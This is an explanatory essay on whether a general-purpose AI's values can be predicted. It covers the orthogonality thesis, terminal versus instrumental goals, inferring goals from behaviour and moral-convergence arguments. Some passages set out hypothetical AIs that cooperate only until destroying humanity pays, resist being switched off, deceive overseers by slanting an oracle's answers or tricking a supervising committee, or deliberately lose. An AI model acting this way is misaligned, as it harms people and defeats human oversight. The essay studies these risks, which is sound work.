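# Can the Values of a General-Purpose AI Be Predicted?

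## What it would mean to predict an AI's values

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people or better. A single system could, for example, draft a contract, find the fault in a boiler design and teach a child fractions. This definition doesn't specify what such a system would want. It might care about people, ignore them, wish them harm, refuse to use violence, or have no aims of its own. The question is how much anyone could know about its values in advance.

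General-purpose AI is another name for AGI, though some writers use it more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, applies the term to any AI that can perform a variety of tasks, including today's chatbots. AGI requires more than that, and researchers disagree about how much more. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten equally weighted abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that language models already qualify. Johnson reports for the university that part of their case is that no person knows everything or solves every problem either.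 A reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on standard tests does not amount to general intelligence. The dispute matters here mainly because the closer present models are to AGI, the more directly evidence about them bears on what an AGI would value.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. A system that outdid the best physicists at physics and the best diplomats at negotiation would be getting close.

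### Goals and values

An agent is anything, whether a person or a program, that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A terminal goal, or final goal, is one the agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps achieve another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun as an example of a terminal goal and making plastic as an example of an instrumental one. People make plastic because it is useful, not because they love making it.

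One way to tell them apart is to take away the end and see whether the means keeps its point. In the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a shopper wants chocolate, so plans to drive to the supermarket, so picks up the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. The drive loses its point at once, and so do the keys, but the shopper still wants chocolate. (Whether chocolate is itself only a means to pleasure is a fair question. It can be hard to say where the chain stops, for people as well as for AIs.)

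An agent's values are its terminal goals and the principles that limit how it pursues them. For example, a runner may want to win but refuse to take drugs to do it. A runner with the same goal but without that principle might act very differently, so a correct list of an AI's goals would still miss an important part of its values.

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone choosing dinner might give curry 10, soup 6 and going hungry 0. The numbers can also be used to compare gambles. A coin toss between curry and hunger averages 5, so this diner should take the soup, which has a 6. Much of the theory of AI goals assumes an agent that maximizes such a function. Real systems may not fit that assumption. The entry *Terminal Value* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, cautions that the concept of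 a terminal value does not usefully apply to every AI.

### Five possibilities

Suppose an AGI is considering whether to build a dam that would flood a village. The AGI's values could take at least five forms.

| Values | What they involve | How the village would figure |
|---|---|---|
| Humane | Human welfare matters for its own sake | The villagers' interests count for and against the dam |
| Pacifist | Opposition to violence | The AI will not drive anyone out by force, though it may buy the land |
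| Indifferent | Human welfare has no weight | The village matters only if it raises the cost of the dam |
| Hostile | Harm to people has positive weight | The flood is a reason to build |
| No terminal goal | The AI pursues nothing for its own sake | The answer depends on instructions, or on habits from training |

A real system could combine these pure cases. An AI could refuse to hurt anyone and still not care how they live, or it could be humane towards some people and indifferent to the rest.

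Bostrom found nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel. It also seemed possible to him that one would care only about making as many paperclips as it could. His later paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), adds an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi forever. These examples illustrate his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. They show what could exist but don't estimate how likely it is.

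Films tend to portray superintelligent AI as hostile. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reports that nearly all serious writers on superintelligence reject this picture as anthropomorphic, because it gives a machine human malice without explaining where the malice came from. They worry instead that an AI would be indifferent to people. Eden compares this indifference to the way people treat other species. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because they wish to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without anyone setting out to exterminate it, and a road crew will destroy an anthill that lies in the path of a motorway.

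The comparisons show that one party can harm another without malice. Eden also suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the cleverer party may be. The comparisons support this less well, because people spend money protecting birds and frogs, which are far less intelligent than they are.

Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would let it calculate more digits, but they take matter and energy that people also use. People might also try to switch the AI off or change its goal. As long as cooperating with humanity yields the most digits, the AI cooperates, perhaps for years. If it comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it has a reason to do that, and none of its values count against it. The argument assumes that the AI has the power to do this and no principles that forbid it.

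### Predicting a goal, the odds, or the behavior

Suppose a company will switch on an AGI next year, and three forecasters make different kinds of predictions about its values or what follows from them. Anna names an exact terminal goal, human health. Ben gives a probability distribution over goals, with 60% on humane values, 30% on indifference and 10% on everything else. Carla has no opinion about the AGI's goals but forecasts its behavior, saying that it will try to get more computing power. Any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong or uninformative.

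Probabilities like Ben's can be honest but contain almost no information. Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* gives an example from chess. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each of them 5%, your probabilities are guaranteed to match the frequencies in the long run, but you have shown no insight into chess. A chess forecaster can at least be checked against thousands of moves. Nobody has a comparable record of AGIs and their goals, so odds on an AGI's values can be judged only by the reasoning behind them.

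Chess also shows that an outcome can be predicted without predicting the actions that lead to it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines watching Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. A poor player can only guess at the best move, and would make the same guess for either man in a given position, but still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but can be confident of arriving. According to Yudkowsky, the passenger needs to know that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

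You expect to lose to Deep Blue because you know it selects moves that lead to a win, not because you have added up guesses about each move. Arbital's article shows this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have given to Deep Blue's moves in that position. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet you have a much better chance of beating RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strong idea that you missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

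The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its terminal goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

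The proof rules out only perfect prediction of every decision, which is less than the paper's title suggests. A weak chess player can still foresee some of a champion's moves, such as the recapture of a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can do better than chance, and notes that Deep Blue's developers knew it would try to win even though they did not know how. People can also predict a superintelligence's play when a task is simple enough that they already know the best moves, as in noughts and crosses.

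Skill makes an outcome easier to predict only for someone who already knows what goal the skill serves. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win, because chess defines the goal. An AGI's goal is in doubt, so we can't assume its skill will make the outcome easier to predict.

### Why behavior does not reveal the goal

An observer may not be able to infer an agent's values from its actions alone, because the same actions can come from different combinations of goals and ability. Someone who loses every game of chess to a six-year-old may be a weak player or may be losing on purpose.

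Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe an agent with two parts. A reward function *R* scores each action in each situation, and so stands for the goal. A planner *p* turns the reward function into behavior, and contains all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The observer sees only the result, a policy *π*, which says what the agent does in every situation:

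*p*(*R*) = *π*

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. For example, three different explanations fit every game that a superb chess program will ever play. The program may have the goal of winning and a planner that picks the best moves for its goal, the goal of losing and a planner that picks the worst moves for its goal, or no goal and a planner that produces the same moves whatever the goal.

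Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe each explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation with no goal is among the simplest of all. An observer has to make assumptions about the agent, for instance that it is fairly good at getting what it wants, and those assumptions cannot come from the behavior alone.

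The result is less serious for AI than it may sound. It concerns an observer who sees only behavior, whereas an AI's developers also know how they built and trained it. And someone who had the complete policy would not need the goal, since the policy already gives the agent's action in every situation. In practice, people see an AI in a limited number of tests and want to know what it will do in new situations. A wrong guess about the goal matters there, because the AI that calculates pi and the AI that serves humanity could pass the same tests and behave differently later.

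We can sometimes learn what means a system uses without knowing its end. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside it could infer that they carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

### Where a prediction could come from

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom lists three ways to approach predicting a superintelligence's motives. The first is design competence. If the makers can reliably give the AI the goal they choose, we can work out that goal by knowing who they are and what they want. The second is inheritance. An AI copied directly from a human template, such as a detailed simulation of a particular brain, might keep that person's motives. The third is convergent instrumental reasons. Some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so we can foresee some of an agent's intermediate aims without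 knowing its final one. Even then, Bostrom adds, we may not be able to foresee its specific actions, because a superintelligence could find ways of pursuing those aims that have not occurred to us.

Design competence is a difficult basis for predicting a current model's values, because developers do not write the model's behavior by hand. In pretraining, a model works through billions or trillions of examples, mostly human text, and learns to predict what comes next. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in its network. Developers then use post-training to push the model towards the behavior they want. This includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely when it scores well. The score may come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from a check on whether the answer is correct.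 The finished model is a very large collection of connection strengths that contains no written statement of its goals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of such models as still poorly understood.

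## The claim that goals are independent of intelligence

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee that a mind will be humane. If it did, we could predict that a superintelligence would be humane without knowing how it was trained or by whom.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the thesis at length, starting with examples of scientists. Charles Darwin was humanitarian, Isaac Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist, ran lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army. These examples show that a person can be very intelligent and have very little kindness. But a handful of cases can't show that the two traits are unrelated, because even a strong tendency has exceptions.

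### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom compares intelligence and goals to "orthogonal axes", meaning axes at right angles, like those of a graph. The comparison is loose because goals have no natural order. Each point on the graph stands for a possible agent, such as an unintelligent one that wants to cure malaria or a brilliant one that wants to count sand. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to given ends, and does not include judging which ends are good.

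He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to play a part in an agent's decisions to count as the agent's own, and this may require a certain amount of processing power. A thermostat with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights stored on a chip does not value human rights. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

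Armstrong writes more bluntly that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals, which include counting sand, serving humanity and harming it.

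Bostrom argues that this claim strikes many people as wrong because the minds people have met span only a narrow range. Possible minds could differ far more than human ones do. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the bawdy television comedian, seem about as different as two people can be, yet their brains had the same layers and the same types of cell.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and each is another chance that at least one wants paperclips. The same reasoning works for nearly any property. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer version of the same entry, considers the objection that some minds must then also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds might all be weak or defective. The number of possible minds therefore makes it plausible that some mind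 wants paperclips, but leaves open whether that mind could be any good at getting them.

### Hume, and what if he was wrong

An intelligent agent will presumably form true beliefs, and any about right and wrong might change what it wants. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that beliefs alone could never do this. Someone who believes there is soup in the kitchen won't go there for it unless they also want soup. If Hume was right, even an AI that knew everything about ethics would act on that knowledge only if it had a desire to.

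Philosophers still argue about this, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- An agent might have desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate, as a smoker's craving can defeat a sincere belief that smoking is bad.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. A superb engineer could have no moral beliefs at all.
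- A system might be highly intelligent without having anything much like human beliefs or desires, and its makers might be able to point it at any goal.

Any one of these would be enough, but each is only a possibility. We can't infer from them how often moral beliefs would motivate an AI. Whether reflection would improve an AI's values is a further question.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. On Monday he would choose an operation without anesthetic on Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this pattern is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still have great intelligence in the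 sense that the thesis uses. He could be excellent at finding a surgeon, comparing prices and planning his week around the operation.

Some philosophers prefer to call an agent intelligent only if its goals are reasonable. That definition would make the thesis false without making anyone safer. Yudkowsky points out that a paperclip maximizer able to build a shell around a star to collect its energy is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent.

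### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong puts moral philosophy aside and asks what goals an AI could have. He starts with idealized agents, moves on to AIs about as capable as an average person, and ends with superhuman ones.

His main idealized agent is AIXI, the invention of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. As Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains, AIXI works in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, together with a reward *r*ₖ, which is a number. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards,

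*r*ₖ + *r*ₖ₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ

where *m* is the last cycle of its life.

AIXI predicts what will happen by considering every computer program that could be generating its world. It gives a program of length *l* bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. It throws out any program that conflicts with what it has perceived so far and plans using the rest.

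The goal enters AIXI's formula only through the reward, so AIXI would use the same formula to plan for paperclips or for cured patients, depending on which produced the reward. Armstrong argues that anyone could pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so the thesis seems true of ideal agents.

One difficulty with relying on AIXI is that no computer could run it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that AIXI cannot model itself as part of its world, because it models only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI.

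The other concerns AIXI's goal, which is to maximize its reward number. If it could get a higher number by tampering with the paperclip counter, it would have no reason to make the paperclips. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a computable variant, can only have goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of creating real diamonds. So AIXI is better evidence that an ideal planner could maximize any reward signal than that one could have any goal.

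*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly closes this gap. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions. They prove that a best policy exists if this function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to the score. Otherwise, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent scores 1 − 1/*t* for first taking a certain action at step *t*. Acting at step 2 scores 0.5 and acting at step 100 scores 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever scores nothing. The utility function still scores what the agent does and perceives, so a goal about diamonds has to be defined through the agent's perceptions.

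Armstrong next needs agents that could physically exist. He imagines giving something like AIXI a goal and asking it to design a smaller agent that could pursue the goal in our world. If it could succeed, such an agent is possible, even though its designer is not. This isn't a proof, because even a perfect designer can only find a design that exists. The thought experiment is meant to show how much anyone who rejects the thesis has to claim. They have to claim that, for some goal, a highly motivated human society with a million years and vast resources would fail to build an efficient AI that pursued it, and that no training or evolution could ever produce one.

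Among human-level AIs, the claim is easiest to defend for a program with a separate utility function, because its makers could swap that function for another. Armstrong admits that neural networks, evolved programs and people have no such part, so he gives other arguments. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a close enough copy of a person would share that person's goals. People will also do almost anything as a means to something else, such as staying alive when someone holds a gun to their head. Armstrong proposes an AI that works in a similar way. A simple component measures progress towards some goal and punishes the rest of the system for falling short. The rest has survival as its only goal, so it works hard at the goal it is given.

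It's debatable whether the goal is terminal for this AI, because the hostage component would stop work as soon as it found a way to disarm the gunman. Armstrong replies that a component at all like a human would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some real hostages come to side with their captors.

Superhuman AIs are the hardest case, because the process that creates them might be unable to produce some goals. Armstrong distinguishes incompleteness, the claim that large categories of goals are impossible for them, from convergence, the claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because designers who foresaw it would do everything they could to preserve their chosen goal, and they would have to fail nearly every time. He concedes that this argument is weaker against incompleteness.

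He also argues from oracles, which are superintelligences that give accurate answers to questions, such as what would follow from a certain decision. Suppose a human-level AI wants paperclips. It asks the oracle about each of its options and takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the AI and the oracle amount to a superintelligent agent that wants paperclips. So anyone who rejects the thesis must also say that nobody could build an oracle. I find this the best of his arguments, although it depends heavily on the oracle's answers being accurate, and a superintelligence with goals of its own might slant them. Armstrong accepts a similar limit on another of his proposals, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence. That proposal fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

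Armstrong does not say that he has proved the thesis for AIs that people could build, only that his arguments make it more likely.

### The alien who pays for paperclips

Yudkowsky gives a shorter argument. Suppose an alien credibly offers humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips each plan would yield and looking for a plan that yields a lot. They would also make sure to eat, since they need food to keep working. If people can do all this reasoning for money, it should be possible for another mind to do the same reasoning because it wants paperclips for their own sake.

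*Orthogonality*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the claim with tiny titanium cubes. Someone who has to sell cubes to feed a family won't stop because cubes are boring, and neither would an AI whose actions depended directly on what produces the most cubes. The AI might get full marks in an ethics exam, but its knowledge of ethics would not affect what it did.

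Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that an agent that pursues paperclips is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, and that its task is only as hard as the goal itself. Some goals are impossible for any agent. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid, so an agent that wanted this would fail too.

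The argument has a gap, because the people in the story have ordinary human motives and make paperclips only as a job. Their success shows that a mind can plan well for paperclips, but not that it could go on wanting them while it learned, rewrote itself and built successors. Yudkowsky accepts that it would count against the thesis if keeping such a goal turned out to be especially difficult.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up this point in the comments on Arbital's version, where he called Yudkowsky's 99% confidence "way too high". Systems that simply want to expand their own influence may have a basic advantage, and complicated goals may make an agent somewhat less efficient, because it has to store them and apply them throughout its thinking. The loss of efficiency might be small. In Christiano's toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity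 varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time.

Christiano also thought that if the thesis were false, high intelligence would be much more likely to rule out human values than the goal of making paperclips. Intelligence could favor simple or selfish goals just as easily as the good ones that critics of the thesis often hope it favors.

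### One planner with different goals

Suppose an AI is deciding what to do with some land and has found three plans. It predicts how many paperclips each plan would produce, how many people the plan would help and how many hectares it would leave untouched.

- Plan A makes 100 paperclips, helps nobody and leaves no land untouched: (100, 0, 0).
- Plan B makes 10 paperclips, helps 80 people and leaves 20 hectares: (10, 80, 20).
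- Plan C makes no paperclips, helps nobody and leaves 100 hectares: (0, 0, 100).

The AI can't choose a plan from the predictions alone. It also needs a utility function. The table gives the scores under four utility functions.

| What earns a point | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each paperclip | 100 | 10 | 0 | A |
| Each person helped | 0 | 80 | 0 | B |
| Each untouched hectare | 0 | 20 | 100 | C |
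| Any of the three | 100 | 110 | 100 | B |

All four rows use the same predictions, so the AI is equally intelligent in each. Changing only the utility function changes the plan.

A better search finds two more plans, D (400, 0, 0) and E (0, 300, 10). The AI whose goal is paperclips switches from A to D, raising its score from 100 to 400. The AI whose goal is to help people switches from B to E and helps 300. The AI whose goal is untouched land stays with C. Because the old plans are still available, a better search can't lower the best score under any of the functions, as long as the predictions are right.

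The last row is more worrying. The AI that gives a point for anything used to choose B, which helped 80 people. It now chooses D, which helps nobody but scores 400, against 310 for E. Its values have not changed. Anyone who had watched only the weaker version might have concluded that it cared about people and also liked paperclips.

The example works because the planner keeps its predictions separate from its utility function. Today's models have no separate component where a developer could replace one goal with another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the separation is unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but argues that beliefs and values are intertwined,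 so some values change as thinking improves.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor considers the view that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases, which is the opposite extreme from Bostrom's. According to Taylor, the main trouble with the convergence view is that the standard theories of an ideal agent don't specify the agent's utility function.

Goals and intelligence are probably linked in anything that learns. This link doesn't rule out a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer, but it gives us reason to expect that some goals will accompany high intelligence more often than others.

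### Four claims with one name

People use "the orthogonality thesis" for at least four different claims.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal are possible | A large class of goals that no such agent could have |
| They are no harder to build than agents with other goals | A goal that makes the agent or its construction more difficult |
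| Almost any goal can go with high intelligence in every environment | A setting in which intelligent agents would give up certain goals |
| Intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the AIs people will build | A tendency for more intelligent AIs to be kinder, or crueler |

Bostrom claims that a superintelligence could in principle have almost any goal, but he says that giving it a goal of our choosing might not be easy in practice. He also thinks some goals would be easier to build in than others. For example, he thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values.

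Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis concerns the difficulty of the agent's own thinking, not the difficulty of making the agent. A mind that wants cubes could be simple and efficient even if nobody knew how to train one. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instill than others, and that the thesis has no bearing on which ones.

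Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, also use the term "strong orthogonality thesis", but they mean the claim that orthogonality holds in every environment. They argue that an AGI among powerful rivals might change its own goals to win the rivals' trust. That would refute the strong thesis as they define it, but highly intelligent paperclip maximizers would still be possible in other environments. Two people who reject "strong orthogonality" may therefore be rejecting different claims.

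The claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated would matter most to a forecaster. The name "orthogonality thesis" encourages this claim, because statisticians sometimes call uncorrelated variables orthogonal, but it does not follow from the possibility of combining any level of intelligence with any goal. Suppose people build 500 ordinary AIs and 500 superintelligent ones. Of the ordinary AIs, 250 are humane and 250 want paperclips. Of the superintelligent ones, 499 are humane and one wants paperclips. Every pairing of intelligence and goal exists, as the thesis allows, yet intelligence is excellent evidence about goals. An AI picked at random has about a 75% chance of being humane, and learning that it is superintelligent raises that to 99.8%. If instead one superintelligent AI were humane and 499 wanted paperclips, every pairing would still exist, but learning that an AI was superintelligent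 would lower the chance that it was humane from about 25% to 0.2%.

A lack of correlation also wouldn't mean that AIs were dangerous. If 99% of AIs were humane at every level of intelligence, knowing an AI's intelligence wouldn't help us predict its goals, but we could still be fairly confident that the next one would be humane.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean only that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That refutes the argument that we can relax because a superintelligence is bound to be good, but it doesn't establish whether the chance of a bad one is 90% or one in a million.

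Bostrom himself says that predicting an agent's behavior "need not be intractable", even when the agent is a superintelligence we can't fully understand. Armstrong thinks that, for people who build AIs, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence won't produce good goals by itself. He expects the first AIs to come from a specific team, using specific methods and probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. A forecaster could infer a good deal about an AI's values from those facts, even if they could infer nothing from its intelligence.

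## Whether greater intelligence would lead to better values

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis think any sufficiently intelligent agent would end up with good values, an idea known as moral convergence. If they are right, we could infer a lot about an AI's values from its intelligence, and a superintelligence that began by wanting paperclips would come to want something more worthwhile.

Good behavior from a more intelligent AI wouldn't be enough to confirm that it had better values, because it might be kind only as a means to some other goal. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might make an AI treat people well. It might find kindness useful, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that these are insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately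 provide for them.

### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

One argument for moral convergence starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It has three premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who knows a moral truth is moved to act on it.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. *Bostrom on superintelligence* (2014) calls this the motivating belief objection. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), the mathematician Olle Häggström treats moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the usual theory of AI goals. The others are goals that refer to themselves, the physicist Max Tegmark's worry that a goal may lose its meaning as an AI learns more physics, and the messiness of human motives.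 Häggström finds all four "far from conclusive".

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the nature of morality, 65% of whom accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Premise 3 also requires motivational internalism, the view that moral judgment motivates by itself, and only 41% accepted or leaned towards that. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these philosophers would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower. A survey can't settle the matter, but anyone who is confident of the whole argument disagrees with most specialists about at least one of its premises.

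Critics often defend premise 2, that a superintelligence would discover moral truths, by comparing morality with mathematics. They argue that an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and that moral truths may be no harder to discover. These critics add that we can imagine a genius who denies evolution, but nobody expects a superintelligence to deny it, so imagining a brilliant paperclip maximizer proves little about what a real superintelligence would be like.

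Errors in mathematics can hinder an AI's goals in ways that errors in morality may not. If an AI that aims to make paperclips gets its calculus wrong, it will design machines that break, and it will make fewer paperclips. The same AI could wrongly believe that suffering doesn't matter and still make just as many. Its failures would lead it to correct its calculus but might never reveal the moral error. It would have to notice that error by reasoning alone, and the error might be consistent with everything else it believed.

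Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. Externalists, who reject it, point to the amoralist, a person who can write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Many internalists hold only that moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or fully rational, and an AI might be neither. Even if an AI's moral judgments did motivate it, a stronger desire could override them, as often happens to smokers who resolve to quit.

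Dung argues that even if the strongest form of internalism is true, it doesn't show that greater intelligence would lead to better values. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could be completely unmoved by ethics, but they say that such a professor doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, and perhaps uses the word "wrong" for whatever other people call wrong. Their view is about what counts as a moral judgment, so it doesn't predict what a clever agent will do. Dung finds it "not comforting" that if a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist can conclude that it never made a genuine moral judgment.

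So the argument depends on what it means to know a moral truth. If it means being able to give the right answers, a superintelligence could well know what is right and not act on it. If it also means being motivated to act on those answers, premise 3 is true by definition, but a superintelligence might lack this kind of knowledge. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes and examines Bostrom's reply, which relies on the same distinction. He allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, but argues that an agent could be faultless at finding means to its ends and still lack some faculty that full comprehension requires. A critic who insists that intelligence is the only faculty required is assuming what the argument was supposed to show.

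### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attack the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They set it out like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

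Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. They argue that an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, meaning the human kind but more of it. The claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal, however, is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to given ends.

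They then suppose that both premises use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was worth doing, and stop. A superintelligence is supposed to outdo people in virtually every field, so it should also be able to question a goal and drop it.

Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero has a lot of it within chess and Go, which it plays better than any person, but it isn't dangerous because it has no information about anything outside the game. A dangerous chess program would have to reason about more than the game and recognize, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. If an AI can rethink its situation as the general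 does, it is unclear why it would stop before rethinking its own final goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary superintelligence that wants to win at Go. In the usual story, it can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it apparently never concludes that stabbing its opponent would hurt and should be avoided, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that it can have the first kind of thought but not the second.

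A defender of the risk argument could say that a superintelligence would keep its goal for any of four reasons. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, takes them one at a time:

- **It can't reflect on its goals.** He rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do what people can.
- **It can reflect but doesn't.** He expects it to reflect constantly on its instrumental goals and sometimes on its final goal. How often may depend on its design.
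- **It reflects but doesn't revise its goal.** He thinks this is what would nearly always happen.
- **It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one.** He rejects this too, because by an AI's goal he means whatever its actions aim at.

Häggström gives a reason why reflection would rarely change the goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard of what is better, and so far its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. (It might if a more powerful AI offered it a mountain of paperclips for doing so.)

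Häggström answers the AlphaGo+++ example in the same way. The AI can consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, but it rejects the thought as false because, for this AI, utility means winning at Go. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, and he argues that it could make the AI less likely to believe this thought too. If someone explained that "negative utility" meant less pleasure in the world, the AI would agree that killing everyone has negative utility and carry on.

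A forum discussion of the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In suicide chess, the pieces move much as they do in chess, but each player's goal is to lose them. A program could understand both games perfectly, and this knowledge wouldn't give it a reason to play one rather than the other.

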